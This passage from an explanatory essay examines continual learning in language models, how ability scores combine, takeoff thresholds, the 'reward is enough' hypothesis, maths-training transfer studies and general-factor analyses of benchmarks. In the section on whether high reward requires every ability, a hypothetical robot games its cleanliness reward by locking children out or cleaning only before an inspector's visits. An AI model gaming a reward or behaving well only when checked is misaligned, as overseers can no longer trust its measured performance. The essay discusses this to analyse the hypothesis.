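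That paper also claims that frozen models need more examples to learn tasks that combine several skills, if there is a limit on how much they can learn from their context. As a simplified example, suppose a firm has 20 drafting rules and a lease may involve any three of them, which makes 1,140 possible combinations. A system that can combine rules needs to learn only the 20 rules, while one that can only imitate stored examples might need an example of every combination.

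Good language models can combine instructions they have never seen together, so this limit may not matter in practice. The paper acknowledges that a model may extrapolate from retrieved notes. The comparison with human notebooks can also mislead, because a person can't reread 200 pages before answering each email, but a language model can do that quickly. It can therefore rely on written instructions where a person would have to know the material. The objection is strongest for skills that nobody can put into words. The lawyer may recognise a risky clause at once without being able to explain how, so neither she nor the assistant can write a note describing how to do it.

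### Putting lessons into the weights

The alternative is to let training continue after deployment, so that experience changes the model itself. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a model can use knowledge in its weights quickly, without looking anything up, and can often apply it to tasks that nobody planned for. But the weights hold facts, procedures and rules of behaviour mixed together, which makes it hard to update one of them separately.

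This also causes the forgetting that Nguyen noted in networks trained on new data, known as catastrophic forgetting. For example, a model might have a single weight, w, with an error of (w − 1)² on an old task and (w − 3)² on a new one. Training on the old task sets w to 1. Training on the new task alone then moves w to 3, which reduces the new error to 0 but raises the old error from 0 to 4. Training on both together would give w = 2 and an error of 1 on each. A real network has billions of weights, so some setting may do well on both tasks, but training on the new task alone does not favor such a setting over one that does well only on the new task. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, though this means storing the old data and paying to train on it again.

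An adapter limits the damage by leaving the original weights alone and adding a small number of new ones. The most common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a large grid of weights W with

W + B × A

where W stays fixed and training changes only the two thin grids B and A. If W is 4,096 weights wide and 4,096 high, it contains about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 8, meaning that its thin grids are eight weights across, has 65,536 weights, or about 0.4% as many. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a long-term memory might take the form of an adapter that keeps adjusting as the system gains experience.

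The firm could also remove an adapter that turned out badly. But if the assistant puts every lesson into one adapter, later lessons can overwrite earlier ones. If it trains a separate adapter for each lesson, it has to choose the right adapter for each task, which brings back the problem of retrieval.

In test-time training, the model changes some of its weights while it works on a task, usually by learning from the text it has just received. This can help with a difficult document, but if the system discards the changes afterwards, nothing carries over to the next day. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, say that recent attempts to make language models less static have one or more of four problems: they need a lot of computation, need external components, generalise poorly or make the model forget what it learned before.

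Behrouz and colleagues compare current models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new ones. They attribute this to how quickly different parts of a transformer change. The attention layers respond to every new word, while the feed-forward layers, which store much of what the model learned in training, don't change afterward. The model has no parts that change at intermediate speeds and could move what it learns in a conversation into long-term storage.

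As a remedy, Behrouz and colleagues propose a continuum memory system, a set of network blocks that update at different rates. In an invented example, one block might update every ten words, another every 1,000 and another every 100,000. The fastest would pick up the lawyer's correction almost immediately but soon overwrite it. The slower blocks would take longer to change but keep what they learned for longer. Behrouz and colleagues say that knowledge lost from one part of the system can be partly recovered from another.

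They combined this memory with a component that learns how to modify itself, and called the result Hope. Their tests of its continual learning included a new language, questions about a new collection of documents, and image or text categories that arrived in stages, so the model had to learn the latest ones without forgetting the rest. They reported promising results on these and on long-context tasks, but described their models as proofs of concept. They focused on memory formation during or soon after an experience, and left aside the later stage in which a sleeping brain replays and reorganises what it has learned.

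A model that rewrites itself could also become unstable. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which applies the idea to image models, controls the size of each update and proves that this stops certain errors from growing. That is useful, but neither project shows a language model learning a job over months.

Khoja and Hiscott quote the heads of three leading companies, who discussed the problem in different ways in August 2025. Demis Hassabis named memory as a key missing capability. Sam Altman of OpenAI, talking about GPT-6, said that people "want memory" and product features that require the company to understand them. Saved notes might meet that demand. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that a model could update its weights while working through its context, and thought that existing ideas were close to a solution. By 2026, Hassabis and Nguyen still regarded long-term continual learning as unfinished.

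### When is a substitute good enough?

A customer has little reason to care where the lesson is stored. If the assistant applies the firm's drafting rules correctly for a year at an acceptable cost, the system remembers them well enough. It would get credit for this under both Legg and Hutter's definition and Burnell and colleagues' method.

Hendrycks and colleagues want their tests to isolate the ability, because a substitute may work on the test and fail outside it. This is a good reason to test the substitute more rigorously, but not to reject every system that uses notes. A tester could give one assistant 50 corrections and another 5,000, to see whether more experience makes the notes less reliable. She could also assign leases in which several corrections interact, or which require a rule that the lawyer has often demonstrated but never stated. As a control, a third assistant would do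 the same work without corrections.

A system that stored facts and preferences in notes might pass the test with 50 corrections and fail the others. That result would suggest that it can remember instructions, but not that it can acquire a skill through practice. If it passed every test, saying that it lacked continual learning because its weights hadn't changed would be a claim about its design, with no obvious consequence for its usefulness.

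### What one weak ability does to the total

Suppose a substitute fails and one ability really is missing. How much that matters depends on how the abilities combine. Imagine a system with ten abilities, each scored from 0 to 1, of which nine are perfect. Three simple ways of combining them are

mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀) ÷ 10

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀)^(1/10)

minimum = the lowest of the ten scores

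and they give very different totals:

| Score on the tenth ability | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.901 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean suits a collection of separate jobs that each need one ability. If the assistant can answer only nine of the ten kinds of question a firm sends it, the firm can still use it for those nine and send the tenth kind to a person.

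Multiplying success rates suits a job whose stages must all succeed. If nine stages always succeed and the tenth succeeds one time in ten, the whole job succeeds one time in ten. The geometric mean of the ten rates is 0.79, which is the success rate each stage would need to produce the same result if all were equally reliable. Because this figure describes the average stage, it makes the system look much better than its success rate on the whole job does.

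The minimum suits work done in stages, as on a production line. If the assistant can read 100 leases a day but check only ten against the firm's past decisions, it finishes ten a day, and reading twice as fast would not change that.

These are points on a scale. Economists often combine inputs with the formula

total = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

where p sets how easily one input can replace another. At p = 1, the formula gives the mean. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, and as p becomes very negative, it approaches the minimum. At p = −1, a system with nine perfect abilities and one at 0.1 scores about 0.53.

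Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, but they add up its scores, which is equivalent to taking the mean. The geometric mean and the minimum are stricter, but they would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 an overall score of zero, because both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, even though GPT-5 could do far more. In most uses of those models, evidently either strong abilities made up for the missing one or the task didn't need it.

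Compensation requires a different calculation, because when either of two abilities can do a job, the better one determines the result. If the assistant's own memory scores 0 but its notes work as well as a memory that scores 0.5, the table should show 0.5. On a year-long task, the notes might score only 0.1.

### Would the last missing ability bring sudden progress?

If the minimum is the right formula, developers could improve nine abilities for years without changing the total, then see it rise steeply when they improved the tenth. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), suggests that long-term memory and continuous learning could be this kind of "missing piece". It compares the effect to a nuclear reaction, which dies out if each neutron releases slightly less than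 one new neutron on average, but keeps growing if the average is slightly more than one.

Yudkowsky suggested something similar in 2008, when he wrote of a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". *Missing gear for intelligence*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, distinguishes such a gear, which can be small, from a "secret sauce", a large conceptual breakthrough that explains most of intelligence. Continual learning could be either, since it might come from a minor change to existing training methods or require a new kind of network.

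The main evidence for such thresholds comes from human evolution. Human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains but have much the same parts, yet only humans have been to the Moon. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on LessWrong, describes AI researcher Paul Christiano's reply that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, so a small change could greatly improve it. AI developers select for useful abilities all the time, so they should find such easy gains earlier.

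AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) examines whether progress will jump suddenly around the development of AGI. It measures a jump by the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. Jumps of more than ten years are rare in technology, and AI Impacts had verified only about five. Its researchers found no convincing argument that AGI would be an exception, but they regarded the question as open.

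AI Impacts considers an argument from "payoff thresholds" that bears directly on a missing ability. According to this argument, steady technical progress can produce a sudden change in usefulness, as when slightly better boats allow people to reach the next island. AI Impacts replies that if crossing a threshold is worth a lot, people will spend heavily to cross it early. They may then get a much better product at a much higher price, so the value for money doesn't jump. Khoja and Hiscott say that continual learning already receives substantial resources, which is consistent with this reply. But spending can't guarantee a new idea, and developers can't aim at a threshold if they don't know where it is.

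The argument from "uneven skills" is that by the time a machine's weakest ability matches a person's, its other abilities will be far better. The first machine that could replace a lawyer completely would therefore be superhuman in most respects. AI Impacts answers that people can use a machine before then for what it does well and supply the rest themselves, as drivers did when they used computers to navigate. In the law firm, the lawyer can remember the drafting rules while the assistant writes.

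This reply only partly succeeds, because the person can become the bottleneck. Suppose a job takes a lawyer ten hours, one of which depends on remembering past work. An assistant that does the other nine hours of work 90 times as fast cuts the job to 66 minutes, 60 of which are the lawyer's. If a new version could also do her part 90 times as fast, the job would take less than seven minutes. Adding that last ability would make the work about ten times faster than it already was with the earlier version. AI Impacts accepts a version of this point when it notes that a computer can't give its speed to a human driver.

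The LessWrong essay gives examples of both patterns. Guns improved gradually because even poor ones had some advantages over crossbows, while a nuclear bomb that lacks one essential part doesn't explode at all. The essay also describes a disagreement between Christiano and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Christiano would expect an AI system that is good at several important abilities but poor at one to be reasonably capable, and the researchers would expect it to be much less so. Christiano's view is closer to the mean in the table, and theirs is closer to the minimum.

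Even when the total is the lowest ability score, one weak ability isn't enough to produce a jump. If memory improves from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.3, the total rises gradually too. A jump also requires the ability to arrive suddenly, or its first crude version to make a large difference. With the geometric mean, a crude version does make a large difference, since a rise from 0 to 0.01 in the ability takes the total from 0 to 0.63. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky also argues that progress may look gradual only afterwards, once people know which measurement to plot.

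Compensation makes a sudden rise less likely. If notes already work as well as a memory that scores 0.5, a perfect memory would double the minimum, whereas without notes it would raise the minimum from zero. The largest jump could come in work that takes months, where notes are weakest and few people have measured how well they perform. If better notes and adapters let assistants work reliably for a week, then a month, then a year, a true long-term memory would add less when it arrived.

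## Why broad training may produce abilities nobody aimed at

A developer doesn't have to identify a missing ability, or find a substitute for it, if training for something else produces it anyway. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known theoretical case for this. All four authors worked at DeepMind, and one, Richard Sutton, helped found modern reinforcement learning. They hypothesise that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving a single end, the maximisation of reward.

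### One reward, many abilities

Pursuing a single goal can require abilities such as memory and language, so nobody has to reward them separately. A squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them and remember where they are. It may also have to bluff other squirrels that would steal them. Similarly, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need to tell clean plates from dirty ones and remember where things go. It would do better if it could also predict a mess from what people were saying and persuade the children to make less of it.

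The argument has three steps:

1. A rich environment presents so many different situations that earning a high reward in it takes many abilities.
2. An agent that earns the greatest possible reward must therefore have all the abilities that the environment requires.
3. A powerful enough system that learns by trial and error will eventually acquire them.

Silver and colleagues call the last step a conjecture. They think the choice of reward matters little, since even an agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might have to understand tides, use vehicles and found a company. Their real-world example is the board game Go, where researchers had worked separately on openings, tactics and endgames and struggled to combine them. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned all of these together from a single reward, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

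The argument even covers the ability to keep learning. A child might be born in the Arctic or in Africa and grow up to farm or to hunt. No brain could hold the knowledge for every possible life, so a person has to learn what her own life requires. By the same reasoning, an AI assistant that had to serve thousands of law firms, each with its own changing rules, would need to learn each firm's rules on the job.

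### Why predicting text might require understanding

Defenders of language models make a parallel argument about pretraining. When a model predicts the next word, its error, measured in bits, is

error = −log₂(probability the model gave to the correct word)

Suppose a lease sets the rent at £1,150 a month, "or £13,800 a year". A language model that can predict only that a five-figure sum ending in two zeros comes next might spread its probability evenly over 900 candidates, giving an error of about 9.8 bits. A model that multiplies 1,150 by 12 could give the right answer a probability of 98%, which reduces the error to 0.03 bits. Training that keeps reducing the error should therefore favour arithmetic at some point, although nobody set out to teach it. The same goes for law, geography or people's motives, wherever knowledge of them makes the next word easier to predict.

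But each such ability can lower a model's average error only slightly. If a multiplication problem like this occurs once in 100,000 words, learning to multiply lowers the error by about 0.0001 bits per word. A model with limited size and training time may lower its error more by learning more common patterns. It may also learn only partial rules, as language models often do in arithmetic.

Silver and colleagues accept that text prediction has brought progress on grammar, summarising and dialogue, but doubt that it is enough. They argue that prediction alone gives no basis for choosing actions, and that no collection of text can cover every future need, such as the language people would need to develop to control a new disease. Similarly, a large record of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

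### The bitter lesson

A third argument comes from the history of AI. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concludes from 70 years of research that general methods that use more computation have beaten the alternatives by a large margin. He attributes this mainly to the falling cost of computing. Researchers tend to assume that the computing available to them will stay fixed, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But within a few years much more computing becomes available, and a method that can use it overtakes the hand-built one.

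Sutton adds that the contents of minds are too complex to write down. He thinks developers should build in only the methods that can discover ideas about space, objects or other agents, rather than simple versions of those ideas. His argument counts against designing a part for each missing ability.

But Sutton's lesson is about which methods win, and a method can win at a narrow task. Deep Blue won at chess through search, which fits Sutton's account quite well, yet Chollet uses the same victory to show how much a winning system can lack. More computation makes a system better at its objective, but whether it also produces planning or memory depends on whether the objective requires them.

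### Does a high reward require every ability?

Silver and colleagues claim that any behaviour that maximises cleanliness must yield all the kitchen robot's abilities. This claim is more plausible for the greatest possible reward than for a merely high one. A robot could keep a kitchen very clean by locking the children out, which requires no social skill. Silver and colleagues suggest having a person inspect the kitchen occasionally to judge its cleanliness, but the robot could then earn its reward by cleaning just before each visit.

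Squirrels are also a problem for the argument. They live in the same complex world as people, and talking would presumably help them find food, but they can't do it. This fits Silver and colleagues' expectation that different rewards and environments will lead to different forms of intelligence. But it also means that a rich environment and a simple reward can produce an animal that does very well and still lacks much of what humans call general intelligence.

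TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the hypothesis is almost too vague to mean anything, and that Silver and colleagues keep asserting it because known solutions are consistent with it. This is a fair criticism of the squirrel example. A squirrel's memory helps it eat, but that doesn't show that pursuing food was enough to produce the memory. Some knowledge can't come from an animal's own experience. Silver and colleagues mention the newborn gazelle, which may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. Evolution supplies that knowledge in nature, and the designer would have to supply it in a machine.

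Even if reward is enough in principle, learning these abilities may not be feasible in practice. Silver and colleagues define a good agent as one that succeeds in maximising reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". They don't guarantee how much experience it would need, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments. Pursuing an objective can also lead away from the solution, as it did in Lehman and Stanley's hard maze. Go is unusually favourable because a computer can play millions of games against itself and each has a clear winner, whereas no law firm can give an assistant millions of attempts at year-long work.

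### Can one number stand for many goals?

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that maximising reward may produce intelligence but object to using a single number, or scalar, as the reward. People and animals balance many needs, such as food, safety and company. Silver and colleagues say a scalar can represent a weighted combination of such goals, but weighted sums can miss good compromises.

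For example, suppose an assistant could draft leases in three ways, scored out of ten for speed and for accuracy:

| Method | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rushed | 10 | 0 |
| Painstaking | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

If speed has weight w and accuracy has weight 1 − w, the rushed method scores 10w, the painstaking one 10(1 − w), and the balanced one always 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so the balanced method never wins, even if it is the only one the firm could use. The developer could solve this by rewarding the lower of each method's speed and accuracy scores, which is still a single number, so the example counts more against weighted sums than against scalars. Vamplew and colleagues add that a scalar cannot express some preferences, such as putting one goal absolutely before another.

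They agree that a scalar reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation, but doubt that it accounts for social intelligence, the full complexity of human language, or adapting to new tasks. An agent that has only seen a single total reward has no basis for changing its behaviour when the goal changes. If it had received separate rewards for speed and accuracy, it could have learned about both, and could switch almost at once when accuracy became more important.

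Evolution supports both sides of the dispute over whether one reward is enough. It selects only for reproduction, but the animals it produced have many separate drives, and Vamplew and colleagues argue that these don't reduce to a single signal in the brain. They concede that an artificial agent might likewise develop several internal rewards while pursuing one external reward. But they argue that designing several rewards from the start is more practical and safer, since an agent that would do anything to get pebbles could be dangerous. This is a strong argument about engineering, but it does little to refute the claim that one reward could be enough in principle.

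### What human data leaves out

Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that in "key domains such as mathematics, coding, and science," the knowledge that systems can extract from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit", as Crouse (2025) reports in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*. They expect data from agents' own interactions to dwarf the human data in today's systems, according to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025).

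Their essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), predicts four changes:

- Agents will live in continuing streams of experience instead of short exchanges.
- They will act on and observe their environment directly, and not only through conversation.
- Their rewards will come from what happens in the environment, not from people's judgement of an action in advance.
- They will plan and reason about experience, and not only in human terms.

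The first change is what the forgetful assistant lacks. Sutton made a related point in a talk covered by NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), using a video of a baby exploring its toys. He said the baby was generating new knowledge through experience, which language models could not yet do.

Silver and Sutton share part of the worry about narrow focus. They would change the training so that a system needs the missing abilities, rather than have developers add them one at a time. But their essay is a forecast rather than an experiment, and developers already train language models partly by trial and error, on short problems in subjects such as mathematics and code.

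### Does training in mathematics improve anything else?

Training on maths problems tests whether a narrow reward also produces unrelated abilities. If those abilities don't appear, Silver and colleagues could still be right, because their argument is about rich environments and a set of maths problems is hardly one. But this would be evidence against the hope that training on today's narrow targets will produce everything general intelligence needs.

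Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models and found that most models that were good at mathematics had not improved in other areas. They then trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning raised its score on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, from 13.0% to 55.7%. Its coding score also rose, from 29.7% to 40.6%, as did its score on graduate-level science questions, from 42.6% to 57.7%. Its score on following instructions stayed at about 70% with reinforcement learning, but fell from 69.2% to 42.3% when they instead trained the model to imitate a larger model's worked solutions.

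*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reached a less hopeful conclusion. It compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in others. Results varied widely between models. One coding model with 7 billion weights gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 elsewhere, while the 14-billion-weight version gained about 25 in coding and 24 elsewhere.

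Because these models had trained in different ways, Hu and colleagues also trained copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each. Training on mathematics helped with code but made the model worse at knowledge-heavy questions in fields such as law, medicine and finance. Training on knowledge-heavy questions improved mathematics but not performance on other such questions. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) similarly found that rewarding good answers in open conversation also greatly improved reasoning and coding, while rewarding checkable answers improved conversation much less.

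Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave the same 48,000 maths problems to Qwen3-14B and to Google's Gemma-3-12B. These are some of the scores, in per cent, before and after reinforcement learning:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
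| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling other software) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

With the same mathematics training, planning, common sense and tool use each improved in one model and got worse in the other. So a study of one model is weak evidence of what mathematics training does in general.

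### Format, strategy and ability

Some of these changes in score don't reflect changes in ability. Before any extra training, Qwen scored 10.7% on the planning test in Huan and colleagues' study and 54.3% in Cheng and colleagues', so the apparent gain depends heavily on how the test is run. Cheng and colleagues also looked at why Qwen scored worse at using tools after training. In one case, the trained model still made exactly the right request, but it had acquired a habit of continuing past it. It made up a reply and repeated the request, so the grader marked the answer wrong.

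A large gain in score can also overstate how much a model's reasoning has improved. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes training a model to find counterexamples, which raised its score on one set of maths problems from 13% to 65%. Imitation training alone took it to 55%. On GSM8K, a set of simpler problems, reinforcement learning raised the score only from 83% to 88%. This smaller gain is better evidence of improved reasoning, because the original model already formatted its GSM8K answers properly and imitation training didn't help.

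Cheng and colleagues explain transfer by separating the choice of a strategy from carrying it out. In an idealised version of training, the chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new task becomes

P(favoured and works) ÷ P(favoured)

where both probabilities come from the model before training, and "favoured" means that the training problems most similar to the new task supported the strategy. Suppose the model originally tries calculation half the time, listing cases 30% of the time and asking for more information 20% of the time. Mathematics training favours the first two. If calculation is what the new task needs, the chance of choosing it rises from 50% to 62.5%. If the task needs a request for information, the chance falls from 20% to zero, even though the model never forgot how to ask.

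Real training is less extreme. Across 240 questions, Qwen used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question after training, down from 3.24 before. About 13% of its answers after training used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts at the same question before training, though more attempts might have revealed it. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reports that changing a model's reasoning strategies greatly improved its performance on unfamiliar problems.

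Reinforcement learning may create new abilities or mostly bring out those that pretraining had already produced. Cheng and colleagues let models try each problem 1,024 times. On AIME 2024, Qwen's single-attempt success rate doubled after training, but the share of problems it solved at least once fell from 90% to 83%, a difference of two problems. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that was very hard for the original model, that share rose from 34% to 51%. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) similarly concludes that reinforcement learning can bring out existing knowledge in subjects that pretraining covered well, such as mathematics, and is more likely to build new reasoning skills in poorly covered ones.

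Training on one subject can certainly improve performance on another. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested 12 pairs of different training and test subjects, and the accuracy it could guarantee rose in nine of them. Training on mathematics raised the guarantee for every other subject, but training on database queries lowered the guarantee for mathematics by four points. These studies suggest that skills transfer to tasks that reward similar strategies, a much narrower effect than a general improvement in intelligence.

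### Which abilities an objective rewards

An objective puts an ability under pressure when training includes situations where having it raises the score, and no easier method raises the score as much. The situations must also be common enough to matter, and a crude first version of the ability must usually help. Different kinds of training therefore favour different abilities:

| Training | Abilities it rewards | Abilities it can leave out |
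|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Knowledge of what people write about; using the start of a document to predict the rest | Remembering one user's corrections after training ends |
| Short problems with checkable answers | Catching errors; trying another method | Asking what a vague request means; carrying a lesson to the next problem without more training |
| A long stream of varied work | Remembering, planning ahead, learning new rules | Anything rarely useful, or for which there is an easy substitute |

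The first row helps explain the legal assistant's uneven abilities. Later words in a document often depend on earlier ones, so text prediction rewards a model for picking up a new rule and applying it a page later. The assistant can therefore follow the lawyer's correction for the rest of Monday. But pretraining doesn't reward it for remembering the rule in a new session on Tuesday. Predicting the same text more accurately wouldn't change this, and neither would training on a million more maths problems if the model started afresh on each one.

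The transfer studies can't show whether mathematics training improves that kind of memory, because their tests also consist of separate tasks. A developer could reward memory by training the assistant on months of connected work in which early corrections affected later rewards. Even then, if the assistant could save files, the training might only teach it to keep good notes.

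## Whether abilities in AI systems rise together

The transfer studies retrained a few models and looked for effects on other subjects. Other researchers compare the scores of many existing models. If the models that are best at mathematics also tend to be best at reading, coding and common sense, a developer who works on one of these abilities might improve the others without trying to, and a narrow choice of targets would matter less.

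### One dimension from several tests

Suppose many models take three tests, and the scores on each pair of tests have a correlation of 0.6. A researcher rescales the scores so that each test has a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely the scores spread), which makes the total variance 3. She then finds the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most while having no correlation with the earlier ones. The variance of each component is its eigenvalue.

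When K tests all correlate with one another at r, the eigenvalues are

largest = 1 + (K − 1) × r

each of the others = 1 − r

If every pair among three tests has a correlation of 0.6, the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The first component, which here weights the tests equally, accounts for 2.2 ÷ 3, or 73%, of the variance. If the tests were uncorrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1 and each component would account for 33%.

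A general factor is a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many tests. Researchers estimate it with principal components or with factor analysis, the method behind psychologists' lists of human abilities. It describes differences between models, not how much any of them can do, so a group of models that did badly on everything could still have a strong general factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean the correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities.

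### Studies of model scores

Early results disagreed about how many dimensions there are. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed GPT-3 and its contemporaries and settled on three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and predicting text. Models tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50). The sample had only 29 models and the factors fitted the data poorly, though a method better suited to small samples produced three similar factors.

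Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one strong general factor. Their tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests taken by people. Part of the difference comes from test length, because models can answer thousands of questions without tiring and longer tests are less affected by chance. Among the shorter tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The study also had no tests of spatial ability, which Ilić and Gignac say may have inflated the general factor.

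Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared families of models, each family trained in much the same way at several sizes. The first component was a weighted average of scores on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. Within a family, each tenfold increase in the computation used for training raised this component by about the same amount. Because the component covers so many skills, this is good evidence for the view that broad training will supply many abilities.

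More recent analyses include newer models. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found one large component and a second barely distinguishable from noise. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor on which every test loaded above 0.76. The paper treats this as a limitation of the tests, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

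| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | First component, nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Drawn from a set of 39 | First component, about half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | General factor, 75% |
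| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component, 90% |

These percentages are not directly comparable. Even if the tests were unrelated, one component would account for 20% of the variance across five tests but only about 4% across 27. Epoch AI's figure may also be lower because its tests were more varied, and included watching videos and operating a computer. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, which adds uncertainty.

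Krakauer also looked at whether the general factor was weakening. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four later models. The last group included the first reasoning models, so specialisation could explain the fall, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish this.

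When Krakauer removed the general factor from a set of five tests, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer attributes this to specialised abilities, but a negative average was almost inevitable. The five tests had nearly equal weights in the general factor, so what remains of a model's scores adds up to about zero, and five quantities of equal variance that always add up to zero must have an average correlation of −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Scores on difficult science questions still correlated positively with scores on competition mathematics, as did scores on school arithmetic problems with scores on coding.

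### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the idea of a general dimension into a score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, puts the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the basic formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model should score 50% when C equals D. On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 140 and α = 0.1, a model with C = 130 should score 27%, one with C = 150 should score 73%, and one with C = 170 should score 95%. Epoch AI estimates all the values of C, D and α together, so that the expected scores come close to the real ones.

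Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same test. If a third model scores 90% on an old benchmark and 20% on a new one, the new one is probably harder. Epoch AI can use that difference in difficulty to compare a model that took only the old benchmark with one that took only the new one. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index counts 41 benchmarks, but it requires only four scores to rate a model.

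The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, the highest score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

This rise is evidence that developers have improved more than one or two popular scores, since the leading models have done better on a large and changing set of benchmarks, including harder ones. But the index can't show that there is only one underlying ability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that the method assumes one number describes each model's capability. Epoch AI reports that the method's predictions match the actual scores very well, which supports the assumption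 for the benchmarks in the index.

Epoch AI's indices cannot show whether every ability grows at the same rate. Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, but scales them to rise at the same overall pace as its general index. They can show that a model is unusually good at mathematics for its general score, but not whether mathematics has improved faster than coding since 2023.

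The size of a rise in the index is also hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The modelling assumptions set the size of the steps. Epoch AI warns that developers can train for particular benchmarks, which would make the index overestimate some models' abilities.

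### Rising together for separate reasons

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, and improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want them all and developers put in the work.

For example, an AI company might have separate teams for mathematics and speech recognition, each with its own data and methods. Its first model might score 20% on mathematics and 30% on speech, its second 40% and 50%, and its third 60% and 70%. The scores are perfectly correlated, but if the company closed the speech team, better mathematics would not keep speech improving. This matters for the worry about narrow focus because an ability that no team worked on would not improve.

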